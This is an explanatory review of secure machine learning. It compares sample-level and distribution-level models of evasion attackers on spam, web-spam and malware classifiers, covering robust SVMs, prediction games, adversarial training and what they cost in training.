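# Sample-level and distribution-level attacker assumptions in secure learning, and what they cost in training

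## What does secure learning assume about the attacker?

Secure learning is the branch of machine learning that trains classifiers for use against people who want to fool them. Spam filters, malware scanners and network intrusion detectors all learn from examples to separate malicious inputs from legitimate ones, and somebody profits when a malicious input gets through. Ordinary training assumes that the inputs a classifier receives in use come from the same probability distribution as its training examples. A spammer who rewrites messages to get past the filter deliberately breaks that assumption. A secure learning method replaces it with an explicit assumption about the attacker, and trains the classifier to perform well when that assumption holds.

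Secure learning can make two kinds of assumption about the attacker. A sample-level assumption limits how the attacker may change each malicious sample, for example to at most ten changed words per email. A distribution-level assumption limits how the malicious data as a whole may change, for example how far the word frequencies of all spam may drift from those in the training set. Sample-level assumptions allow more precision, but it is harder to say whether that precision justifies the training time and memory it requires.

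### Classifiers and how they learn

A classifier works on a list of numbers, the features, that describe an input. Drebin, a malware detector for Android phones, is a convenient case. It reads an app's files without running the app and checks them against a long list of strings: a permission to send text messages, a call to the function that returns the device's identifier, a web address. Each string is one feature, with the value 1 if the app contains it and 0 if it does not, so that an app becomes a vector $x$ of zeros and ones. Drebin then computes a score

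$$f(x) = w^\top x + b,$$

with one weight in $w$ for each feature and a constant $b$, and it flags the app as malware when the score is zero or more. A classifier of this form is linear.

Training means choosing $w$ and $b$ from $n$ labelled examples, where the label $y_i$ is $+1$ for a malicious sample and $-1$ for a legitimate one. The choice needs a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on an example. Drebin uses a linear support vector machine (SVM), which solves

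$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^\top w + C \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y_i f(x_i)\bigr).$$

The term inside the sum is the hinge loss. A malicious app with a score of 3 has a loss of 0, and one with a score of $-1$ has a loss of 2. An app with a score of 0.4 is classified correctly but still has a loss of 0.6, because its score is below 1. The first term keeps the weights small, which helps prevent overfitting, and $C$ sets the balance between the two terms. Among boundaries that separate the classes, training favors the one with the widest margin on either side.

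This formula doesn't account for an attacker, which leaves the trained classifier vulnerable. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) attacked Drebin with full knowledge of its weights, at a setting where 1% of legitimate apps raise a false alarm. Changing two features in each malicious app lowered the detection rate to 60%. Training had put a lot of weight on a few features, so altering the most heavily weighted one lowered the score by about 2.5 on average.

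### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

The attack considered here is evasion, in which the attacker changes malicious inputs after training so that the classifier accepts them as legitimate. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data. Demontis and colleagues, following earlier work, describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability.

In evasion, the attacker tries to get malicious samples past a filter. The attacker may care about one particular sample, such as malware meant for one person's phone, or about any sample that will pass, as in a mass campaign. Other attackers may try to make the filter useless by provoking false alarms, or to extract private information from it.

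Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge cover the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all of these, which is seldom realistic but gives the defender a worst case to measure against. An attacker with limited knowledge can collect similar data, train a substitute classifier on it and attack the substitute, hoping that whatever fools it also fools the original.

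Capability is where sample-level and distribution-level assumptions part ways. Let $\Omega(x)$ stand for all the altered versions of a malicious sample $x$ that the attacker could actually produce and that would still do their job. The attacker then looks for

$$x^\star = \arg\min_{x' \in \Omega(x)} \hat{w}^\top x',$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the attacker's estimate of the weights. For a linear classifier on zero-or-one features the search is easy. The attacker goes down the features from the heaviest weight to the lightest, deletes those that are present and count towards malware, adds those that are absent and count against it, and stops when the allowed number of changes runs out. As Demontis and colleagues point out, the attacker can do this one sample at a time, because a change to one app places no restriction on the next.

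The contents of $\Omega(x)$ depend heavily on the application. On Android, adding features is mostly safe. An app can request a permission it never uses, or carry a web address in a method that nothing calls. Removing features is much harder. An app that gives up a permission it needs stops working. The attacker can hide a web address by encrypting it and decrypting it when the app runs, but doing the same to a system call may introduce new suspicious calls, and one mistake can make Android shut the app down. For PDF files, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, use keyword counts as features. Their attack can only raise these counts, so $x \le x'$ in every feature, because it is easy to add an object to a PDF but hard to remove one without corrupting the file. Email allows far more changes. A spammer can turn "cheap" into "che4p" and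 pad the message with words that are common in honest mail.

### From altered samples to a shifted distribution

All of this describes an attacker who works sample by sample, yet the same activity also has a description at the level of the whole distribution. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015), in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, write the attack as a map $a$ that takes each malicious sample $x$ to its altered version $a(x)$ and leaves legitimate samples where they are. Let $h(x)$ be the label that the classifier assigns, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The attack then raises the expected error by

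$$R_{\text{test}}(h) - R_{\text{train}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\bigl[\ell(y, h(a(x))) - \ell(y, h(x))\bigr].$$

The two losses are equal for legitimate samples, so they cancel. The difference between the losses is therefore the increase in the fraction of malicious samples that get through, multiplied by the fraction of all samples that are malicious.

Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Cagliari, gives the formula that connects the map to the distribution:

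$$p_{\text{test}}(x' \mid y=+1) = \int p(x' \mid x,\, y=+1)\; p_{\text{train}}(x \mid y=+1)\, dx.$$

The formula takes the probability of drawing a malicious sample $x$ from the training distribution, multiplies it by the probability that the attacker turns $x$ into $x'$, and sums over every possible $x$. If the attacker follows a fixed rule $a$, then $x$ becomes $a(x)$ with probability 1. The probability that a malicious sample falls in some region of feature space is then the probability, under the training distribution, of drawing a malicious sample that $a$ sends there. The formula also covers attackers who act partly at random, as spammers do when they stuff messages with words from a dictionary.

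The change from $p_{\text{train}}$ to $p_{\text{test}}$ is called adversarial drift. An attacker who edits messages one by one causes this drift without thinking about distributions, so the sample level and the distribution level describe the same event. Russu acknowledges that the formula is of little direct use for designing an algorithm, but it is valuable because it makes the connection between the two levels explicit.

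### An example in one dimension

Suppose a single score describes each sample. Legitimate scores are spread evenly between $-11$ and $-1$, malicious ones evenly between 0 and 10, and the classifier flags everything at or above some boundary. Without an attack, any boundary from just above $-1$ up to 0 makes no errors. An SVM would place the boundary at $-0.5$, halfway across the gap.

Now give the attacker a per-sample budget of 2, so that each malicious sample can move down by at most 2. With the boundary at 0, every malicious sample that starts below 2 can cross it, and that is a fifth of them. Lower boundaries do better, up to a point:

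| Boundary | Malicious samples that can evade | Legitimate samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| −0.5 | 15% | 0% |
| −1 | 10% | 0% |
| −1.5 | 5% | 5% |
| −2 | 0% | 10% |

Moving the boundary from 0 to $-1$ halves the evasion rate without adding false alarms. Ordinary training doesn't favor this move, because all of these boundaries fit the training data equally well. Below $-1$, each further point of evasion prevented adds one point of false alarms. Whether to go further depends on which error does more harm, and a company that must not lose honest mail would probably stop at $-1$.

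The same table follows from a distribution-level description. If every malicious sample moves the full distance, malicious scores end up spread evenly between $-2$ and 8, and a defender who assumed only this new distribution would calculate the same percentages. (A lazier attacker who knows the boundary might move only the samples that can cross it. The drifted distribution would then look different, but the evasion rates would not.)

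The drifted distribution alone does not show how far each sample moved, though. Suppose the attacker instead changes each malicious score $x$ to $8 - x$. The scores are again spread evenly between $-2$ and 8, but the sample that started at 10 has moved down by 12, and the one that started at 0 has moved up by 8. Because many maps produce the same distribution, a per-sample budget contains information that the distribution does not.

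### The distinction and its origin

*Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Demontis, 2018), another Cagliari thesis, draws the contrast in general terms. Some defences simulate the attacker's manipulations during training, and others build the drift directly into the training objective. According to Demontis, both have a similar effect, shifting the malicious distribution, and differ only in "the level at which assumptions on the attacker model are made", which is either each malicious sample or the global distribution of such samples. Working at the sample level lets the defender define the possible manipulations more finely, which Demontis considers an advantage when the application constrains what an attacker can change.

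Suppose that in this example the defender also knows that the attacker cannot alter malicious samples scoring below 1, because the attack depends on the very features that produce those scores. The samples that can move start at 1 or higher, so none of them can fall below $-1$. A boundary at $-1$ now stops every attack and raises no false alarms. A defender who assumes only that malicious scores may fall by up to 2 would still expect to have to choose between 10% evasion and 10% false alarms. The defender could put the restriction into a distribution-level assumption by describing the drift region by region, but this would more or less restate the sample-level constraint.

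Russu used nearly the same sentences a year before Demontis's thesis. Earlier papers come close to drawing the distinction but do not state it. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) says that a generative classifier, which models how the data in each class are distributed, can include a model of the attack distribution, while a discriminative one, which learns only the boundary, can add generated attack samples to its training set. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper is dated 2020 although its newest references are from 2014, list game-theoretical and probabilistic models of the attacker side by side without commenting on the level at which either makes its assumptions. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues do much the same.

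The two theses also classify the existing methods differently. Demontis groups robust optimisation, which trains against the worst case in a set of allowed changes, with probabilistic models that include drift directly in the objective. Russu classes worst-case methods as sample-level and reserves direct modelling of drift for generative models. Russu's classification seems better. Training an SVM to withstand the deletion of up to a set number of features from any email does change the objective, but the assumption about the attacker applies to each email separately.

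### What the theses claim about cost

Demontis writes that secure learning techniques tend to have a much higher training complexity than their non-secure versions, especially in computing time and memory. Demontis counts this among the main reasons practitioners have not adopted them, along with theoretical requirements that are hard to meet and, in some cases, complicated implementations. The claim about training complexity covers sample-level and distribution-level methods, as well as defences that add a second classifier to detect attacks.

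Russu says the sample-level approach in particular is more demanding to train because it is more detailed. Game-theoretical methods have to simulate attacks during training and readjust the classifier repeatedly. They also need conditions that guarantee a unique equilibrium, a point at which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. One such method requires the attacker's objective to be twice differentiable. At least in principle, this rules out attackers who prefer to change a few features a lot, because the usual measure of their effort, the sum of absolute changes, is not differentiable everywhere. Methods that minimise a worst-case loss don't require solving a game, but according to Russu they too train more slowly and use more memory than their ordinary counterparts.

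Both claims deserve some caution. Complaints about heavy computation were already a standard way for the same research group to introduce a less demanding method. Biggio and colleagues open their 2015 paper with one, as does *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* (Russu, Demontis and colleagues, 2016). The complaint may still be right, since simulating an attacker plausibly takes time. But the comparison is always with an ordinary classifier that has no defence. Neither Demontis nor Russu, when making the claim, times a sample-level method against a distribution-level one on the same problem.

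## How is an attacker modelled one malicious sample at a time?

A sample-level method trains the classifier against the worst change that the attacker could make to each sample. Instead of the ordinary loss on $x_i$, the learner counts the largest loss over $\Omega(x_i)$, the altered versions that the attacker could produce:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^\top w + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x_i'\in\Omega(x_i)} \ell\bigl(y_i, f(x_i')\bigr).$$

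The maximisation is the inner problem, and the sets $\Omega(x_i)$ together make up the uncertainty set. If the attacker cannot modify legitimate samples, $\Omega(x_i)$ contains only $x_i$ for each legitimate sample, and the loss on that sample is the ordinary loss.

The maximum is inside the sum because each sample has its own budget, so the attacker's problem splits into $n$ separate problems. If the samples shared a budget, the attacker could not solve for each one separately, and the maximum would have to go outside the sum.

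For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the loss on any fixed version of a sample is convex in the weights. The maximum of convex functions is also convex, so the learner's problem is convex and training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Training still requires choosing $\Omega$ and solving the inner problem.

### Deleting the most useful features

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) let the attacker set $K$ features of each sample to zero. They had failing sensors and dead camera pixels in mind as well as spammers, so in their model legitimate samples lose features too.

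For a linear classifier the inner problem is as easy as the attack on Drebin was. Leaving out the constant $b$, the score multiplied by the label is a sum of contributions $c_{ij} = y_i w_j x_{ij}$, one for each feature, and the attacker deletes the $K$ largest. If $s_i$ is the sum of those $K$ contributions, the worst-case loss on sample $i$ is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y_i w^\top x_i + s_i\bigr).$$

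Take a spam email that contains five words, each counted once, and an attacker who can delete two of them. Here are two sets of weights that give the email the same score:

| | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|
| free | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| pills | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| click | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| offer | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| meeting | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Score of the email | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Score after the worst two deletions | 0.3 | 0.9 |
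| Worst-case hinge loss | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The ordinary training loss is zero in both columns. Deleting "free" and "pills" removes 1.6 of the 1.9 under A, while deleting any two of the four spam words removes only 1.0 under B, so B has the lower loss in robust training.

Globerson and Roweis say the attacker can delete up to $K$ features, but their formula has the attacker delete exactly $K$. The difference matters only when a sample has fewer than $K$ features whose deletion helps the attacker or has no effect. An email contains a tiny part of the vocabulary, so the attacker can always use leftover deletions on words that aren't in the email.

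Knowing the attacker's best move doesn't yet give a training problem that a standard solver accepts, because the learner minimises over $w$ while the attacker maximises over deletions. Linear-programming duality removes the conflict by replacing a maximisation with a minimisation that has the same optimal value. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be 1 if the attacker deletes feature $j$ of sample $i$, and 0 if not. Then

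$$s_i = \max_{\alpha_i}\ \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,c_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\alpha_{ij}\le 1,\quad \sum_j\alpha_{ij}=K.$$

The constraints allow fractional deletions, but these never gain the attacker anything: a linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed region, and at the corners every $\alpha_{ij}$ is 0 or 1. The dual problem is

$$s_i = \min_{z_i,\,v_i}\ K z_i + \sum_j v_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i + v_{ij}\ge c_{ij},\quad v_{ij}\ge 0.$$

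One can read $z_i$ as a threshold and $v_{ij}$ as the amount by which feature $j$'s contribution exceeds it. With weights A, only "free" exceeds a threshold of 0.7, by 0.2, so the total is $2\times 0.7+0.2=1.6$, the same as the $0.9+0.7$ that the attacker removes. Thresholds of 0.9 and 0.2 both give 1.8, and no threshold gives less than 1.6.

Now both sides minimise, and the two problems merge into one quadratic program:

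$$\begin{aligned}\min_{w,\xi,z,v}\quad & \tfrac12 w^\top w + C\sum_i \xi_i\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \xi_i \ge 1 - y_i w^\top x_i + K z_i + \sum_j v_{ij},\quad \xi_i\ge 0,\\ & z_i + v_{ij}\ge y_i w_j x_{ij},\quad v_{ij}\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

The program no longer includes the attacker, but its solution is still exactly the classifier with the smallest worst-case loss. Removing the attacker adds a variable $v_{ij}$ for every pair of a sample and a feature, which makes the program far larger than that of an ordinary SVM.

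An ordinary SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training samples. The robust version also uses a weighted sum, but removes a total of $K$ features from each sample. It can remove fractions of features when several tie, as the four spam words do under weights B. Because deletion acts on individual features, the method does not carry over directly to kernel SVMs, which work from similarities between whole samples.

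Globerson and Roweis also considered an attacker who must delete the same $K$ features from every sample. This attacker is weaker but harder to train against, because each choice of features affects all the losses at once. The only method they offer that is guaranteed to find the worst case is to try every combination, and with 57 features and $K=10$ there are about 43 billion. The inner problem is easier to solve when each sample has a separate budget.

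Their spam experiments used training sets of only 50 emails and deleted words from the test emails at random. On a public collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features, the robust classifier made fewer errors than an SVM at every level of deletion, including none. Its advantage with no deletion probably reflects less overfitting, since the method spreads weight over many features. Random deletion is much milder than the attack the classifier was built for. In a related test on handwritten digits with 50 pixels deleted at random, $K=25$ worked best for one pair of digits.

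Globerson, Teo and colleagues reported a larger test in a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008). They trained on 4,000 emails from one inbox and tested on 7,500 from three others, with a vocabulary of 206,908 words. Accuracy rose from 77.2% for the SVM to 86.6% with $K=14$. Nobody attacked the test emails, so the gain is evidence of robustness to a change of inbox, and only indirectly of robustness to a spammer.

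### Any change whose worst case can be found

Spammers do more than delete words. Teo, Globerson and colleagues, in *Convex Learning with Invariances*, replaced deletion with an arbitrary set $S$ of transformations that leave the true label as it is. For images of digits, $S$ might contain small shifts and rotations. For email it might contain changes of capitals and spellings such as "V1agra". With two classes, their loss comes down to

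$$\max_{s\in S}\ \max\bigl(0,\ \Delta(s) - y\,w^\top s(x)\bigr).$$

When $\Delta(s)=1$ for every transformation, this is the hinge loss on the worst altered version. The designer can also soften the boundary of the uncertainty set by lowering $\Delta(s)$ for extreme transformations, so that misclassifying an image too overexposed to read adds less to the loss.

The loss stays convex in the weights whatever $S$ contains. The learner can work without a formula for $S$ as long as it has a procedure that finds the worst transformation of a sample under the current weights. One of Teo and colleagues' training algorithms picks a sample, finds its worst version under the current weights, takes a gradient step on that version and moves to the next sample, so the dual program above is no longer necessary.

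In one model of spam, the attacker can multiply the counts of at most $K$ words by factors between $l$ and $u$. Setting $l=0$ and $u=1$ reduces this to deletion. To find the worst case, the procedure sorts the words by contribution and works inwards from both ends. At each step it either lowers the count of the word that most suggests spam or raises the count of the word that most suggests honest mail, whichever reduces the score more. Suppose the attacker of the five-word email can halve a count or multiply it by eight. Under weights A, seven additional mentions of "meeting" lower the score by 2.1, and halving "free" lowers it by 0.45. Together, these changes take the score from 1.9 to −0.65. Padding does more harm here than deletion, although "meeting" has a modest weight.

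The model covers a spammer who repeats innocent words already in the message, but it still doesn't cover one who adds new ones, because multiplying a count of zero gives zero.

On the same inbox data, Teo and colleagues measured 74.8% accuracy with the ordinary hinge loss, 81.7% when training against deletion and 83.7% when training against scaling. Modelling the richer attacker, scaling, therefore added two points over deletion. The later chapter prepared the word counts differently and reached 86.6% with deletion alone, so data preparation seems to have mattered more than the choice between the two attackers.

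### Moving towards legitimate data

Limiting how many features an attacker can change suits words, but many features are quantities that an attacker can shift a little, such as the amount of a fraudulent payment. In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) instead limit the displacement $\delta_{ij}$ of each feature of each malicious sample and leave legitimate samples unchanged.

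Their free-range attack lets every feature move some fraction of the way to the end of its valid range:

$$C_f\,(x_j^{\min}-x_{ij})\ \le\ \delta_{ij}\ \le\ C_f\,(x_j^{\max}-x_{ij}),$$

where $C_f$ runs from 0 (no attack) to 1 (anywhere in the range). Against a linear classifier, the worst attack pushes every feature to whichever limit lowers the score. No cap applies to the number of features that move, and nothing stops a malicious sample from travelling so far that it would no longer be of any use to its author.

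The restrained attack takes this loss of usefulness into account. The attacker picks a target $x_i^t$, such as the average legitimate sample, and each feature can move only towards the target. The fraction of the distance that it may cover is at most

$$C_\xi\left(1 - C_\delta\,\frac{|x_{ij}^t-x_{ij}|}{|x_{ij}|+|x_{ij}^t|}\right),$$

with both constants between 0 and 1. Suppose a feature has the value 4, the target has 1, and both constants are 1. The ratio is 3/5, so the feature may cover 40% of the distance and fall to 2.8. A feature that starts at 2 may cover two thirds of the distance to the same target. Lowering $C_\delta$ makes the attacker bolder: at 0.5, the first feature could go down to 1.9. At $C_\delta=1$, a feature that is zero in the malicious sample cannot move at all, which rules out adding a new word, as in the scaling model.

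Training still assumes the worst displacement these limits allow. The inner problem is again a linear program, and replacing it with its dual again turns training into one quadratic program, with additional variables for every sample and feature.

Zhou and colleagues tested the classifiers with a simulated attack that matches neither model. They moved each malicious test sample a fixed fraction of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate one. The table shows accuracy in per cent at the middle setting of each method, on the 57-feature email collection and on a set of web pages that includes spam pages.

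| Data and training method | No attack | 30% of the way | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, ordinary SVM | 88.4 | 81.2 | 76.1 | 68.6 |
| Email, free-range ($C_f=0.5$) | 87.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 | 80.4 |
| Email, restrained ($C_\delta=0.5$) | 87.4 | 86.0 | 84.9 | 80.4 |
| Web pages, ordinary SVM | 87.1 | 76.9 | 65.9 | 51.2 |
| Web pages, free-range ($C_f=0.5$) | 68.4 | 64.9 | 61.7 | 65.8 |
| Web pages, restrained ($C_\xi=0.5$) | 85.5 | 83.3 | 77.2 | 64.1 |

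(The SVM rows come from the runs with the restrained model. The runs with the free-range model gave SVM figures that differ by up to about two points.)

On email, both models protect well and lose little accuracy. On web pages, where the classes lie closer together, the free-range model loses almost 19 points even without an attack. At $C_f=0.7$ and above, its accuracy on web pages is 60.6% under every attack, as one would expect from a classifier that assumes malicious samples could go anywhere and so gives every page the same label.

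The restrained model avoids this collapse, but it still loses some performance on web pages when there are no attacks. Zhou and colleagues' own figures show a loss of 1.6 points at the setting in the table and 4.9 at the most aggressive one, although they write that it loses nothing. Attacking one sample at a time produced both a useful classifier and a useless one on the same data, so much depends on whether the limits on the attack are realistic.

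### Attackers with goals of their own

All the methods so far treat training as a zero-sum game, in which whatever the learner loses the attacker gains. Real spammers want their messages delivered at low cost, and they don't care about the filter's other errors. Prediction games, which Brückner and Scheffer introduced, give each side its own objective. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, write the learner's and the attacker's costs as

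$$\begin{aligned}\theta_{L}(w,x') &= \sum_i c_{L,i}\,\ell_{L}(w^\top x_i', y_i) + \rho_{L}\,\tfrac12\|w\|^2,\\ \theta_{A}(w,x') &= \sum_i c_{A,i}\,\ell_{A}(w^\top x_i', y_i) + \rho_{A}\,\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i\tfrac12\|x_i'-x_i\|^2.\end{aligned}$$

The factors $c$ let a message matter more to one side than to the other. The model penalizes the attacker for distance, at a rate set by $\rho_A$, instead of imposing a fixed budget. A high $\rho_A$ describes an attacker who is penalized heavily for changes.

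Brückner and colleagues start at the distribution level, with an attacker who turns the training distribution into another one at some cost, but their game ends up as a sample-level model. Because the learner has only samples, they represent the attacker's change by its effect on each training sample. In their proofs they go further and replace the single attacker with $n$ attackers, each of whom controls one sample.

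The outcome depends on who moves first. In the Stackelberg version, which Brückner and Scheffer developed in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, the learner commits to a classifier and the attacker responds to it:

$$\min_w\ \theta_L\bigl(w,x^\star(w)\bigr)\quad\text{where}\quad x^\star(w)\in\arg\min_{x'}\theta_A(w,x').$$

The Stackelberg game fits an attacker who knows the filter exactly. Brückner and colleagues think this assumption is usually too pessimistic, because email providers do not publish their filters. If the attacker aims only to maximise the learner's loss, the game reduces to the min-max problem.

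In the Nash version both sides move at the same time, and the solution is an equilibrium. A game may have several equilibria. If the learner prepares for one and the attacker plays another, both may do arbitrarily badly, so the learner wants a guarantee that only one exists. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, gave conditions for this, but Kanzow later found a flaw in the proof, and the 2012 paper replaced them. The main conditions are now as follows:

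- Both losses are convex and twice continuously differentiable, and they have the same second derivative with respect to the score.
- Both penalty terms are strongly convex, and both sides choose from bounded, closed, convex sets.
- The penalties are strong enough. When all samples count equally, $\rho_L\rho_A>1$ suffices for the two classifiers that the paper develops.

(A further condition concerns samples that matter differently to the two sides. It holds automatically when the attacker pays for each sample's movement separately, as here.)

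If the attacker is penalized only lightly for changing data, the condition on the penalties requires the learner to keep its weights small, because the training data are then a poor guide to future data. In practice, runs from different starting points still converged to the same equilibrium when the bound was violated up to fourfold, and only larger violations caused trouble. The condition on derivatives excludes the hinge loss, which has a kink, so Brückner and colleagues built their Nash SVM on a smooth substitute. They also built a Nash version of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier whose loss is already smooth.

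They tested both on four email collections, measuring performance by the F-measure, which combines the share of flagged messages that really are spam with the share of spam that gets flagged. On mail from a commercial provider, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.957 against unchanged spam and the Nash version scored 0.924. When the simulated spammer played the equilibrium move, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.912 and the Nash version 0.925. The Nash version therefore lost more on unchanged spam (0.033) than it gained under this attack (0.013).

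The result was stronger on real drift, where the researchers trained on old mail and tested on later mail in chronological order, making 80 comparisons between each pair of methods. The Nash SVM did significantly better than the ordinary SVM in 65 of them and significantly worse in 2. Against an SVM built to withstand the deletion of up to 25 words from each spam message, it did significantly better in 57 and significantly worse in 3. The deletion-resistant SVM did significantly better than the ordinary SVM in only 20 comparisons and significantly worse in 30, a much weaker result than the earlier experiments with deletion had suggested. The game-theoretic methods had little or no advantage on the collection that covered only a few months.

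The defender has to guess $\rho_A$. Brückner and colleagues tried to tune it on more recent emails, but changing its value made almost no difference on those emails, even though it clearly mattered on the test data. They settled on fixed values that did well across a range of other settings.

In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) have the learner and the attacker each choose a probability distribution over moves to minimise their own expected loss. Spammers already add random text to their emails, and a filter that varies its weights is harder to probe. In the SVM version, the learner chooses a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, and the attacker does the same for each feature of each sample. The attacker alters each sample independently of the others.

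Averaging over the random moves smooths out the kink in the hinge loss, so this game can use the hinge loss directly. The SVM version always has an equilibrium, but the proof that it is unique fails because a standard SVM doesn't penalise the constant $b$. Rota Bulò and colleagues could have restored the proof by penalising $b$, but they preferred to keep the standard SVM. They report a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers achieve on spam and PDF malware, including against attacks that differ from those assumed in training.

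### Adversarial training of neural networks

Neural networks lead to the same min-max problem, but without the linear structure that made the inner problem easy. Adversarial training means training on inputs altered to raise the model's current loss. For a network $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, and a cap $\varepsilon$ on the size of each change, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\bigl(y_i, f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\bigr).$$

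The cap applies to each sample separately. In image recognition, it usually limits how far any one pixel can change, and it covers images of every class.

No formula gives the worst $\delta_i$ for a deep network, so training approximates it by gradient steps. The procedure starts from the original input or from a random point near it. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step that way. If the step has gone beyond the cap, the procedure moves the input back to the nearest allowed point. When the cap limits each pixel separately, one step is

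$$\delta_i \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\bigl(\delta_i + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x \ell(y_i,f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i))\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ cuts every entry back to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. After several such steps, training updates $\theta$ with an ordinary gradient step on the altered inputs, and the cycle starts again with the next batch.

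This is essentially the loop that Teo and colleagues used for linear classifiers, but they could find the exact worst case by sorting. Gradient steps may stop at a point that is only locally the worst, so the resulting loss can be smaller than the true worst-case loss. A network trained this way may look safer than it is, and a stronger search can later find an input that the training missed. The learner's problem is also no longer convex in the parameters.

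### What the application allows

The sets $\Omega(x_i)$ can also encode knowledge about the particular attack, such as the rule that keyword counts in a PDF file can only increase. If the same rule applies to the five-word email under weights A, with two additions allowed, the attacker can no longer delete "free" or "pills". The attacker does best by adding "meeting" twice, which lowers the score from 1.9 to 1.3. The worst-case loss falls from 0.7 to zero. The learner can therefore keep relying on the two strong spam words, which it would have to rely on less if the attacker could delete them.

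The drifted distribution alone cannot express this rule, just as it could not express a per-sample budget. Suppose one malicious PDF contains a keyword twice and another contains it five times. If the first count rises to five and the second falls to two, the distribution of counts stays the same, although the rule allows only the first change.

Other constraints tie features together. An Android attacker who hides web addresses by encrypting them has to add a routine that decrypts them. Suppose each of four addresses adds 0.2 to an app's malware score and the decryption routine adds 0.5. Hiding one address raises the score by 0.3, so an attack that considers one change at a time would stop there, even though hiding all four lowers the score by 0.3. Training has to account for the combined change. An inner problem that treats features as independent would either miss it or let the attacker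 hide addresses without adding the routine.

The dual program relied on replacing whole changes with fractional ones, and such links can also make that replacement inexact. Suppose the attacker in this example can make at most four changes, counting the routine as one. The best attack with whole changes hides three addresses and lowers the score by 0.1. If fractions are allowed, the attacker can hide 80% of every address with 80% of a routine and lower the score by 0.24. Training against the fractional attacker is still safe because it overestimates the threat, but the classifier then loses accuracy to protection against an app that nobody can build.

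The existing methods differ a lot in how much of this they can represent. The constants in Zhou and colleagues' method can vary by feature, so a defender can set the limit to zero for any feature the attacker cannot change. This handles fixed features but not links between features. Prediction games have more difficulty. Brückner and colleagues represented each email in their spam experiments as a list of continuous coordinates that mix many words, and the attacker changed those coordinates. A point in that space need not correspond to any actual email, and a rule about one word has no simple equivalent there.

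Malware sets the hardest condition, because the altered program must still run and do its damage, which no list of inequalities can capture. The formulation of Teo and colleagues can handle this in principle, because it requires only a procedure that returns the worst version. Such a procedure could edit the program, run the copies in isolation, discard the broken ones and keep the working one with the lowest score. But their guarantees assume that the procedure finds the worst version, and a search through edits of a real program can try only a small part of what an attacker might.

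## How is an attacker modelled through the distribution of malicious data?

A defender who cannot search through every edit of a program can instead try to describe where in feature space malicious samples will appear, and how often. A purely distribution-level model has no set $\Omega(x_i)$ and no per-sample budget. The defender specifies an altered distribution of malicious data, or a set of such distributions, and trains the classifier to separate the altered data from the legitimate data.

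### A separate distribution for attacked samples

*Design of robust classifiers for adversarial environments* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2011) proposes a model of the malicious data distribution for generative classifiers. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) gives a general version. A hidden variable records whether the attacker has manipulated a sample. The classifier receives only the features, so it has to allow for both possibilities.

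Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the densities of malicious and legitimate training data, $\pi$ the share of malicious samples that the attacker manipulates, and $q$ the density of the manipulated ones. In use, malicious data follow the mixture

$$p_{\text{test}}(x\mid y=+1) = (1-\pi)\,p_+(x) + \pi\,q(x).$$

If the attacker leaves legitimate samples alone, they still follow $p_-$. The classifier with the lowest expected cost flags $x$ when the mixture is large enough relative to $p_-$:

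$$(1-\pi)\,\frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)} + \pi\,\frac{q(x)}{p_-(x)} \ \ge\ \tau.$$

The threshold $\tau$ depends on how common the classes are and how serious each kind of error is. It equals 1 when the classes are equally common and the errors equally serious. The first term is the ordinary likelihood ratio, scaled down. The second raises the total wherever manipulated samples are likely compared with legitimate ones.

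A defender who doesn't know where manipulated samples will fall can make $q$ uniform, with density $1/V$ over a region of volume $V$. The second term becomes $\pi/(V p_-(x))$, which depends only on how rare $x$ is among legitimate samples. The new rule therefore tends to flag a very unusual sample, even if an ordinary likelihood-ratio classifier would accept it for resembling known attacks even less than it resembles legitimate samples. At $\pi=1$ the first term disappears, and the classifier uses the training data only to learn what legitimate samples look like.

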